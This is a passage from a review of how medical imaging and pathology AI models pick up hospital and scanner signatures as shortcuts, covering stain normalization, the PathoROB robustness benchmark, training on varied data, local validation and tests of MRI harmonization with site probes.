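k is the number of groups, n_sf is the number of patients at site s in category f (for example, those with the mutation), and N_f is the total in that category. m_sc is 1 if site s is in group c and 0 otherwise, and each site belongs to exactly one group. Suppose four sites have 30, 30, 20 and 10 patients with a mutation. With three groups, the target is 30 patients per group, and combining the two smallest sites meets it. The software must balance the patients without the mutation at the same time. It achieved a perfect balance for 32 of the 58 features and left a meaningful imbalance for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where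 fewer sites had contributed.

Site-preserving splits give a more realistic estimate of accuracy but do not stop the finished model from using a shortcut. They can also penalize a model for learning a real biological pattern that appears at only one site. Howard and colleagues recommended external validation as well. They still advised developers to use color correction because other studies had found that it improved accuracy on outside data.

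### Stain normalization and foundation models

Many pathology developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabeled tissue images. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a much smaller classifier on those features. Because the training collections are large and varied, developers might hope that the features don't reflect which hospital a slide came from.

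Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine histopathology foundation models with and without stain normalization. Reinhard normalization shifts an image's colors so that the average and spread of each color channel match those of a reference image. Macenko normalization, which the prostate study also tested, adjusts the two stains separately to match the reference.

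The researchers trained probes to identify the source site from the features of patches in two collections, one of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals and the other of lung tumors from five sites. Before normalization, a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, almost always identified the correct Dutch hospital. After either normalization method, it was still right more than 97% of the time for most models. On the lung tumors, it was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with about 20% for guessing.

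Normalization interfered more with simpler probes that compare patches by overall similarity. Kömen and colleagues inferred that it removes the most prominent part of the signature but leaves subtler traces that a linear probe can still detect. This supports the critics' claim that normalization mainly removes what people would notice.

To test whether a classifier would use those traces, the team trained it to distinguish tumor from normal tissue using 30,000 patches, half of them tumor. They split the tumor patches between the Dutch hospitals evenly, then two to one, then five to one, and finally took them all from one hospital. They split the normal patches in the opposite proportions. In the test set, all the tumor patches came from the hospital that supplied none in the most extreme training set.

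With an even split, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was already substantially lower at five to one, and it was below the 50% expected from guessing when hospital and diagnosis matched completely. Stain normalization raised accuracy in the lopsided sets, but it stayed far below the even-split level, and still below 50% in the extreme case. Few real hospitals would reverse the training pattern so completely, so the drop at a new hospital should be smaller. But the amount of training data stayed the same, and the fall below 50% is hard to explain unless the classifiers were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

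### Measuring robustness with PathoROB

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, traced individual errors to the hospital. They classified each patch by its nearest neighbors, the patches with the most similar features. When this gave the wrong cancer type, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbors came from. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, one of the ten models tested, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors came from the same hospital.

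Kömen, de Jong and others developed this approach into PathoROB, a public benchmark published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers and covers 28 biological classes, such as tumor types, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work.

Its main measure is the robustness index, which counts two kinds of neighbors. SO neighbors have the same biological class as a patch but come from another center. OS neighbors have another class but come from the same center. The index adds up both counts over all patches:

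RI = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbors. Six are tumor patches from A, and one is a normal patch from B. These seven are ignored because they don't show whether class or hospital made them similar. Of the other four, three are tumor patches from B and one is a normal patch from A, so this patch alone would give an index of 0.75. An index near 1 means biology mostly determines which patches are similar, and an index near 0 means the hospital does.

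The benchmark exposed weaknesses in all 20 foundation models tested. The team could identify a patch's medical center from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more diverse data did better, as did models trained on both images and text reports. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer models, summarizes the PathoROB team's results and gives the index's range as 0.463 to 0.877.

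The PathoROB team also tried to correct the problem without retraining the foundation models. One approach combined stain normalization with batch correction, which adjusts the features to reduce differences between centers. These corrections substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by those differences but did not eliminate it.

The robustness index has weaknesses of its own. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, showed that on PathoROB's lymph node images, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbors that counted toward the index, depending on the model. They proposed a margin that gives every patch a score:

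margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest OS patches. A positive margin means that biology outweighs the hospital for that patch. Virchow2, one of the best models, had a median margin of 0.20, so for a typical patch the OS neighbors were 1.5 times as far away as the SO neighbors. But the hospital was at least as influential as biology for 12.9% of patches with Virchow2 and 99.3% with Hibou-L, the worst model.

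### Changing the model instead of the images

The best index scores come from retraining the foundation model, which shows how much of the problem developers can fix without upstream standardization.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 by retraining them. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's features grouped lymph node patches by medical center rather than by whether they contained cancer. Afterward, the features grouped the patches by whether they contained cancer, although none of the five centers had supplied data for the retraining.

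*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not published their training method. It describes an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses tissue samples prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. During training, the model receives a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and must find the same spot among 900 patches that all have another combination. Because those 900 patches share a style, recognizing the style does not help.

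SPECTRA raised the index for all seven models tested, to between 0.84 and 0.91. The team also used this index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on a fresh test. Calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match how often predictions are right, got worse for several models.

### A detectable signature may go unused

Supporters of standardization can reply that a diagnostic model does not necessarily use a signature just because it is detectable. The pneumonia experiment supports this reply, because recognizing the hospital helped a network only when the hospitals had different pneumonia rates.

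*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) provides similar evidence from eye images. The amount of information about age and sex in a model's features did not predict how much its disease classifier relied on that information. Reliance depended on how age and sex were related to the disease in the training data. The study did not test hospitals, but the same logic would apply to them.

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, used adversarial training, as the Parkinson's study did, to remove hospital information from foundation model features. For the model UNI2-h, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while accuracy in distinguishing two types of breast cancer stayed at 92%, so the classifier evidently did not need the hospital information. But Zhang had balanced the cancer types and hospitals, so a shortcut would have improved accuracy little.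 All the patches also came from the same four hospitals, so performance at other hospitals is unknown.

A detectable hospital signature is a useful warning sign, but it does not establish how much a particular classifier uses the signature. In Grisi and colleagues' results on the lymph node images, a probe identified the hospital from Virchow2's features with 95.7% accuracy, even though the model's robustness index was 0.806. Features can therefore carry a strong signature and still be organized mainly by biology. However, across the 20 models, those with higher probe accuracy also tended to have lower margins, and models with lower margins generally lost more accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked.

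Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, trained classifiers on features from eight foundation models to predict survival from bowel cancer. They examined the classifiers' predictions on a test set of 2,875 patients, each with two slides from the same tumor. A British laboratory prepared and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory prepared the other and scanned it on five scanners.

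For six of the eight foundation models, the classifiers put between 85% and 91% of patients in the same risk group when given two versions of their slides. For Phikon-v2 the figure was 82%, and for Hibou-L it was 75%, so one patient in four changed groups. Real differences between two slices of a tumor could explain some of the disagreement, but not differences between scans of the same slide.

The team then retrained the small classifiers with an added penalty for giving different scores to scans of the same tissue. Agreement rose above 93% for every model except Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, and survival predictions were at least as accurate. The retrained classifiers had largely learned to ignore the scanner signature, but it remained in the features from the unchanged foundation models, where a probe could detect it with at least 98.6% accuracy.

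These results show that ordinary classifiers respond to the scanner, but not that they learned to associate particular scanners with survival. A classifier's scores can be unstable because the images have changed, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. The direct evidence of shortcuts comes from the Chicago slides and from the experiments that deliberately linked hospital and diagnosis.

### Whether people stop looking

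Hospitals treat different patients, and image processing cannot change that. Howard and colleagues found that breast cancer patients at different sites differed in age, ancestry, tumor subtype and how often the disease progressed within three years. Cancer stage varied between sites for all six types of cancer they studied.

The claim also assumes that visible differences prompt people to investigate, and some evidence supports this. In the pneumonia study, the inverted colors of the emergency department's X-rays helped researchers find the shortcut between departments. If software had corrected the colors, they would have had one fewer clue.

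The last step in the argument is that people do not replace the lost clue with other checks. This step is the weakest, because the pathology studies measured networks and not the behavior of the people who build or buy them. Most medical imaging studies already fail to test for shortcuts, so standardization cannot be the main reason that people overlook them. BIFOLD also reports that developers have begun to publish PathoROB scores alongside accuracy, which suggests that at least some of them still look for differences between hospitals.

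A model can score well on PathoROB and still give misleading results at a hospital where the disease is much rarer, because the benchmark's datasets are balanced across medical centers to keep differences in disease rates from distorting the comparison. Measures of accuracy can also miss the effects of a shift. *Contrastive fine-tuning* cites a study in which different scanners digitized the same slides, and the models' calibration shifted although their AUC remained largely stable.

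Researchers could test whether standardization makes people less careful by comparing teams that use standardized data with teams that do not. If both groups compared disease rates, reviewed labels and tested models at new hospitals equally often, standardization would not be making them less careful. The claim would also matter less if monitoring software could still detect a change in patients after the images were standardized. Standardization might even make such changes easier to detect, because when different scanners produce similar images, a sudden change in a model's scores is more likely to come from the patients.

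## The view that models should be trained on varied data and checked locally

Supporters of this view doubt that any standard could make hospitals similar enough for a model to rely on it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement procedures differ from place to place and change over time. Supporters conclude that developers should train a model to ignore the differences between hospitals, and that each hospital should test the model on its own patients.

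Supporters of this view object that uniform data leaves a network unprepared for variation. If every training image has the same color balance, the network never has to recognize a tumor in any other. It may then fail at a hospital with an old scanner, a skipped calibration or new software that the standard does not cover. For example, the prostate network, trained on images from a single scanner model, missed about half of the cancers at Stavanger without calibration. Researchers could test the argument directly by training one network on standardized images and another on varied ones, then trying both at a hospital that departs from the standard.

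### Training on several hospitals

The simplest way to get varied data is to pool images from several hospitals. Scanner traces then vary while the signs of disease stay the same, so a model should learn to rely on the signs of disease. But if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, pooling creates a shortcut, because scanner traces then help predict the disease.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often this happens in chest X-rays, using four public collections and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from both, then tested the two networks on new images from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy in its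 worst group.

In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding training images from the second hospital lowered this score. In 37 of those 47, the errors suggested a shortcut, because accuracy rose among patients whose diagnosis a network could guess from their hospital's disease rate and fell among the rest. Adding a hospital where the disease was rarer tended to do more harm. A second hospital almost always helped networks recognize an enlarged heart but seldom helped with pneumonia, which is harder to detect.

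The choice of classification threshold may explain part of the harm. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was only 0.16, so about half the networks were wrong for at least 84% of that group. A different threshold might have changed some of the comparisons.

In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) first trained a network on unlabeled X-rays pooled from NIH and CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The network learned to give two randomly cropped and rotated copies of the same X-ray similar features, and to keep those features apart from the features of other X-rays. It could not link hospital to disease at this stage because it had no diagnoses. The researchers then trained a simple pneumonia classifier on the features, using only NIH labels.

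On a third collection, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.674 for one whose features came from a network trained on everyday photographs. The variety of hospitals may have contributed little to this gain. The study could not isolate its effect because it did not include a network trained on unlabeled X-rays from one hospital. The third collection, which the Radiological Society of North America assembled for a competition, also drew its images from the NIH archive, so it did not test the classifier on data from a new hospital.

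Public datasets often overlap. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (*Dataset Collections*, 2026) searched 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 pairs of exact or near duplicates. A developer who pools public data may therefore get less variety than expected from the number of datasets, and may also test a network on scans that were in its training data.

### Random changes during training

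Developers can also vary training images through augmentation, which changes them at random, as Howard and colleagues did with color. The label stays the same, so a network that relies on the altered property makes mistakes and has to learn more stable features. Unlike image translation, which redraws every hospital's images in one style, augmentation exposes the network to many styles and requires no extra work from the hospital that later uses the network.

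Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, compared augmentation with harmonization on retinal photographs. They trained five kinds of network on each of three public datasets and tested them on the other two. The average AUC fell from 0.913 on held-back images from the training dataset to 0.702 on the others. Pooling two datasets for training did not help, and the AUC on the third was 0.695.

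For harmonization, the researchers shifted the colors of every training and test photograph to match the average and spread of colors in the training dataset. For augmentation, they altered only the training images, randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 40%, and hue slightly. Harmonization raised the AUC on the other datasets to 0.755 and augmentation raised it to 0.754, so each closed about a quarter of the gap. With either method, the networks raised fewer false alarms but missed more glaucoma. With augmentation, they cleared 73% of healthy eyes, up from 51%, but caught only 61% of glaucoma cases, down from 73%.

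Neither method helped on a fourth dataset, G1020, where the AUC stayed at about 0.5. Even networks trained on G1020 itself reached only 0.523. The labels may depend on something that the photographs do not show or that the researchers cropped out, and changing the colors cannot fix either problem.

Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, added random noise to chest X-rays while training networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They used four types of noise that imitate flaws in taking, sending or storing an image. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a small random amount, speckle noise shifts bright pixels more than dark ones, Poisson noise imitates the uneven arrival of X-rays at the detector, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. The main training set had only 509 images. They had already partly standardized the images by cropping them to the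 chest and giving them the same size and brightness scale.

The table shows the average AUC over 31 training runs for each choice of training data. "Familiar" means new images from the training sources, and "outside" means images from the remaining collections.

| Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other pneumonia images | Familiar, no noise | Familiar, noise | Outside, no noise | Outside, noise |
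|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Germany | NIH, United States | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.747 | 0.774 |
| Germany | PadChest, Spain | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.721 | 0.768 |
| BIMCV, Spain | NIH, United States | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.713 |

Noise lowered the AUC on familiar sources and raised it on outside ones in every row. For the two Spanish collections, which came from one regional network, the AUC gap between familiar and outside images shrank from 0.060 to 0.021. However, the gap in the share of COVID-19 cases recognized grew from 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points, because the share fell from 78% to 73% on familiar images and rose slightly on outside images, where it was already higher.

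Adding noise did not help when the two diagnoses came from unrelated sources. Trained on German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images, the models recognized only 12% of outside COVID-19 cases, with or without noise. In every row, each source supplied only one diagnosis, which is the worst-case confounding of the early COVID-19 datasets. The outside collections had the same flaw, so scores on them may partly reflect which training source their images resembled.

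### Separating the hospital from the disease

Rebalancing changes the training data so that a patient's hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the two-hospital example, 400 of A's 1,000 patients had pneumonia, compared with 40 of B's. A developer could raise B's rate to A's 40% either by discarding 900 of B's 960 healthy patients or by showing the network each of B's ill patients 16 times as often. Discarding patients wastes most of B's images, and repeating the ill ones makes the network rely heavily on the same 40 people.

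Compton and colleagues tried balancing the data by discarding healthy patients. In the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced data 45 times but beat training on a single hospital only 33 times. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the network worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it left less data to train on.

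Disentanglement splits the network's internal features into two parts. One part has to predict the disease. The other has to predict the confounder, meaning the property that could serve as a shortcut, such as the hospital. Training then minimizes

L = L_classification + λ · L_dependence

L_classification is the average error of the two predictions. L_dependence measures how strongly the two parts of the features depend on each other, and λ sets its weight. If λ is zero, the network can keep traces of the hospital in the disease part whenever they improve its predictions. A larger λ discourages this, but too large a value can also remove useful information about the disease.

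In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens compared three ways of measuring dependence:

- Distance correlation checks whether images that lie far apart in one part of the features also tend to lie far apart in the other.
- MINE trains a small extra network to distinguish real pairings of the two parts from shuffled ones. The better it does, the more information the parts share.
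- MMD compares the overall distributions of the two parts. This is a weaker test, since two parts can have identical distributions and still depend on each other.

They also tested rebalancing, by repeating rare cases, and adversarial removal, the method from the Parkinson's study.

The researchers used three datasets. In the first, networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high, and the confounder was line thickness. In the second, networks looked for fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, and the confounder was the patient's sex. The third consisted of eye scans, some showing small deposits called drusen, and the confounder was a filter added to imitate a scanner flaw. In the training data, the confounder matched the label in 95% of images. In the hardest test, they reversed this link, so a network that relied on the confounder would be wrong about 95% of the time. The table gives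 the AUC in that test.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens concluded that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. Their results on eye scans clearly support this, but on the X-rays, the only dataset with a natural medical confounder, the difference of 0.01 was well within the variation between training runs. The difference was larger in the features. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still correctly guess a patient's sex from the disease part of the X-ray features 67% of the time. With distance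 correlation added, it was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. MINE did about as well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for the combination.

The researchers also varied how strongly the confounder was linked to the label in the training data. With the digits, no method helped much until the link reached about 85%, but at 98% the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. With the eye scans, gains began at about 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. With the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. These methods therefore matter most when the confounder and label are strongly linked, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

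All the methods require the confounder to be known in advance and labeled on every image. When one shortcut disappears, a network may switch to another that nobody labeled. None of the confounders was a hospital, and none of the tests used data from a hospital left out of training. There is some evidence from real hospitals in pathology, where Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) retrained foundation models to reduce the differences between hospitals' features. Their paper, *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, reports consistent improvements at other hospitals, even when the models had no data from them.

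### Corrections that did not carry over

A correction for shortcut learning can work in the training hospital and fail elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined this for shortcuts based on age, race and sex. They trained 3,456 networks to recognize four kinds of findings in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. They trained some normally and others with corrections such as rebalancing and adversarial removal. They then measured each network's fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often it missed disease.

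In Boston, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults when detecting an enlarged heart, and some corrections closed it with little loss of AUC.

The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, the networks with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were positively but weakly related. A network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often, but on the Boston images it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men.

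Choosing the networks whose features contained the least information about age, race and sex led, on average, to smaller gaps at the other sites than choosing the networks with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the corrections, adversarial removal did best. These results are evidence for training networks to ignore irrelevant differences, but the gaps at other sites were still hard to predict. Fairer networks also tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. Yang and colleagues concluded that hospitals should continuously monitor overall performance and performance in each group.

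### Recurring local validation

Many developers treat external validation as the last test before hospitals use a model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that this is a mistake. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and success on one or two of them says little about a hospital with different patients and routines. They propose that each hospital test the model itself, in four steps:

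1. The hospital runs the model on its own past cases.
2. The model then runs in silent mode, in which it processes new patients and staff compare its answers with the actual diagnoses, but the answers do not affect care.
3. Developers adjust the model using the data from the silent period.
4. The hospital repeats the test at intervals after doctors start using the model.

They borrowed the approach from software companies, which routinely monitor and retrain their models. They also cite a medical precedent, the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates patients' risk of sepsis. After critics reported poor results, the developer said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

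The proposal is an argument, not an experiment, so it does not show that patients do better at hospitals that test this way. The main advantage of local testing is that it can expose any kind of shift. If only 16% of a model's alarms were correct, as at hospital B in the earlier example, a test on B's own patients would reveal the problem, but a check of how uniform the images looked would not. However, if a hospital judges the model against its own radiologists' labels, the test may give a model a higher score for copying their mistakes.

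Finding a problem also does not solve it. Rahman and colleagues reset each glaucoma network's decision threshold using 48 to 70 labeled images from the new dataset. The share of healthy eyes correctly cleared rose from 51% to 67%, but the share of glaucoma cases caught fell from 73% to 61%. The average of the two rates barely changed, and using up to three times as many images made little difference. A new threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot make a network better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

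### Too few patients to test

Small hospitals may not have enough ill patients for a useful test. Suppose a clinic X-rays 250 people, of whom 10 have pneumonia, and the model catches nine. The estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%, so the model could miss very few cases or as many as four in ten. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, the clinic would need roughly 140 people with pneumonia. If 4% of its patients have pneumonia, it would need about 3,500 X-rays, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis for each.

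Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model. The glaucoma results offer some support for this, because a few dozen images were enough to cut false alarms. But between 26% and 56% of the patients in those datasets had glaucoma. In a screening program where 3.5% of people had it, a sample of 60 would include about two people with glaucoma.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026), a framework for hospitals that want to use AI, recommends more testing for models that will be used more widely or whose errors could do more harm to patients. Under this framework, a hospital that uses a model only on its own patients could do less testing, but a small clinic that relies on one to find cancer could not. The clinics least able to test a model may also need testing most. *The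 Case for Local AI Development*, a paper on X-ray software for former miners in southern Africa, notes that marginalized groups usually suffer the most harm when a model performs worse on unfamiliar patients.

Small clinics could pool their cases to get a more precise test result, but the pooled result would describe each clinic well only if their patients and machines were similar. A shared acquisition standard would make the machines more similar, so local testing at small clinics may work best alongside standardization, even though some supporters of local testing would rather not depend on it.

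## Whether site information is gone after harmonization

Supporters and critics of standardization disagree first about whether a network can still identify where an image came from after harmonization. In pathology, the hospital was still easy to identify after stain normalization. Researchers have tested this most closely in brain MRI, where public collections pool scans from dozens of centers and harmonization software ranges from simple brightness matching to networks that redraw the whole scan.

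### The frozen probe

The most direct check is to scan the same people at every site and compare the scans, but such data exist for only a few scanners. A common substitute is to train a site probe, a classifier that predicts the site, on raw scans and apply it unchanged to the harmonized scans. A drop in accuracy is then taken as a sign that the site information is gone. Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) call this a frozen probe in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*.

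A frozen probe can fail even when the signature is intact. Suppose scans from hospital A have an average brightness of 100 and scans from B an average of 120, and the probe has learned to label scans brighter than 110 as B. Software then darkens every scan by 50. The averages become 50 and 70, so the probe labels every scan A, and its accuracy falls to the 50% expected from guessing. The averages still differ by 20, and a new probe with a threshold of 60 would label every scan correctly.

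### An audit of seven methods

Islam and colleagues tested how misleading the frozen probe is. They took one horizontal slice from each of 1,112 scans from 17 sites in ABIDE I, a public collection made for autism research. They harmonized the slices toward the style of New York University (NYU), the largest site, and tested the probes on 90 people from the other 16 sites. They used seven harmonization methods, running three of them in two versions, which gave ten sets of harmonized images.

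The table shows balanced accuracy, the share of scans identified correctly at each site, averaged over the sites. Guessing gives about 0.06. All the probes were trained only on unharmonized scans. StarGAN is related to the cycle-GAN and translates between many sites with a single network.

| Test images | Frozen probe | Same recipe, five random seeds | Trained four times longer, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
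| Raw scans | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Cycle-GAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, strong setting | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Blurred raw scans | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

Changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices in training such as a network's starting values, moved the score on the cycle-GAN's images anywhere between 0.13 and 0.59. Two laboratories using the same images and recipe could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, one that the cycle-GAN had nearly erased the site and the other that the site was still recognizable in most scans. A probe's accuracy on raw scans did not reveal this problem, since one that scored 0.98 there scored only 0.20 on the cycle-GAN's images. Longer training made the scores steadier and, for most methods, higher.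 For the strong StarGAN setting, it raised the score from 0.21, which looked like a success, to between 0.65 and 0.81, which looked like a failure.

The blur was a control that made scans fuzzier but no more like NYU's, and it moved their brightness slightly further from NYU's. Even so, it lowered the frozen probe's score to 0.07, about the level of guessing, and beat every real harmonization method on the usual test. The probe labeled almost every blurred scan as Yale and none as NYU, whereas most of its errors on the cycle-GAN's images were NYU labels. A researcher can therefore rule out simple damage to the image by checking which site the probe mistakes the scans for.

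HACA3's images still contained site information that the frozen probe missed. The frozen probe scored 0.25 on them, most of its errors were predictions of NYU, and longer training barely changed the score, so by the usual standards HACA3 had worked. But a new probe that Islam and colleagues trained on HACA3's output scored 0.75. A probe given only each image's brightness histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness level, scored 0.71. Part of the drop in the frozen probe's accuracy also came from HACA3's preparatory steps, which correct uneven brightness and align the brain to a template. Those steps alone lowered it from 0.95 to 0.61. The gap between frozen and new probes also appeared for histogram matching, the cycle-GAN and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Probes trained on raw slices scored 0.33 to 0.45 on their images, and probes trained on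 the harmonized slices scored 0.87 to 0.91.

A high score from a retrained probe does not prove that harmonization failed, either. Given only the outline of the head, without brightness, probes identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86. The outline depends on who volunteered at each center and how the scanner framed the head, and a method that corrects contrast should not change it. A retrained probe could therefore still score around 0.8 after software had removed every trace of scanner contrast. The test was repeated on the brain alone to separate the effects of outline and contrast. There, probes given HACA3's full images did no better than probes given only the brain's shape. Brightness histograms still identified the site at 0.48, against 0.10 for a histogram probe trained on raw scans, so some site information also remained in the gray levels.

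The audit covers one collection, one target site and one slice per person, with only 2 to 15 test scans from each site. The researchers used the developers' trained version of HACA3, but wrote the other harmonization software themselves and did not tune it. The scores therefore cannot be used to rank the methods, and a carefully tuned cycle-GAN might hide the site better. The audit still shows that a low frozen-probe score is poor evidence that site information has been removed, since one counterexample would be enough and it found several. Among other steps, Islam and colleagues advise researchers to report results from several fully trained probes, and from probes trained on the harmonized images with controls for head shape and brightness.

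### Earlier tests with retrained probes

Some researchers were training their probes on processed data years before the audit. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, set up conditions that should have made two sites hard to tell apart. They took 296 people from each of two British studies that had used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with very similar settings, and matched the two groups for age and sex. They removed the skull from each scan, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains to a template and gave every scan the same average and spread of brightness.

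A classifier trained on the aligned brain scans identified the correct study for 97% of people, and for 99% when the alignment also stretched every brain to a common size. With gray matter maps alone, accuracy ranged from 80% to 97%, depending on the software and alignment method. More stretching made the studies easier to tell apart, possibly because the software has to estimate new values between the original pixels. A step meant to make scans comparable may therefore have strengthened each study's signature.

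In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (2023), Souza, Wilms and colleagues extended the test to 1,880 scans that other researchers had collected at 41 sites to study Parkinson's disease. They trained a separate network on each of three versions of the data. The networks trained on the raw scans and on the histogram-matched scans both identified the site with 85% accuracy. The third version replaced each scan with a map of how much every point in the brain had to expand or shrink to fit a standard brain. These maps contain no brightness values, yet the network trained on them still identified the site 54% of the time. When Souza and colleagues shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites as a control, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing.

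ComBat, which adjusts each site's measurements to a common average and spread, did better in a study of 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites. In *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to identify the site from either the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or the complexity of its folds. They tested each measure in four age groupings, for eight tests in total. Balanced accuracy fell from between 0.22 and 0.45 before ComBat to between 0.07 and 0.22 afterward, but it was still significantly better than chance in seven of the eight tests.

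Marzi and colleagues also found that ComBat can look better than it is when researchers fit it on all their data before dividing people into training and test groups, as they often do, because the correction has already used the test group. Fitted this way, ComBat appeared to remove the site completely in at least half of the eight tests, compared with one when the researchers fitted it on the training group alone. In simulated data with 36 sites of 25 people each, guessing would identify the right site about 2.8% of the time. The probe was right 2.5% of the time on people whom ComBat had not used, and only 1.0% of the time after ComBat had used everyone.

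A probe that does worse than guessing is a warning sign, and arithmetic probably explains it. ComBat pulls each site's average to roughly the same value. If it uses all 25 people at a site, and the 20 in the training group average slightly above that value, the other five must average below it. The probe learns to associate high values with the site, so it tends to misclassify those five.

The most recent comparison of harmonization methods, by Zurita and colleagues in 2026, uses scans from Psy-ShareD, a collection of psychosis studies whose sites used several different scan sequences. According to *The Psychosis MRI Shared Data Resource*, the Psy-ShareD team offers data harmonized both as images and as measurements. Islam and colleagues report that classifiers retrained after HACA3 could still predict the site in the Psy-ShareD data. This supports the audit's result for HACA3 in patients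 with a different condition.

In these studies, a retrained probe can usually still identify the site after harmonization, but the effect of harmonization on its accuracy varies. Histogram matching made no difference to accuracy across the 41 sites, while ComBat cut it by more than half in most of Marzi's tests. Much of this difference may come from the data rather than the method. Marzi's classifier received eleven numbers per person for each type of measurement, and an image can retain far more information about the site.

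### Site information in a scan that no network has seen

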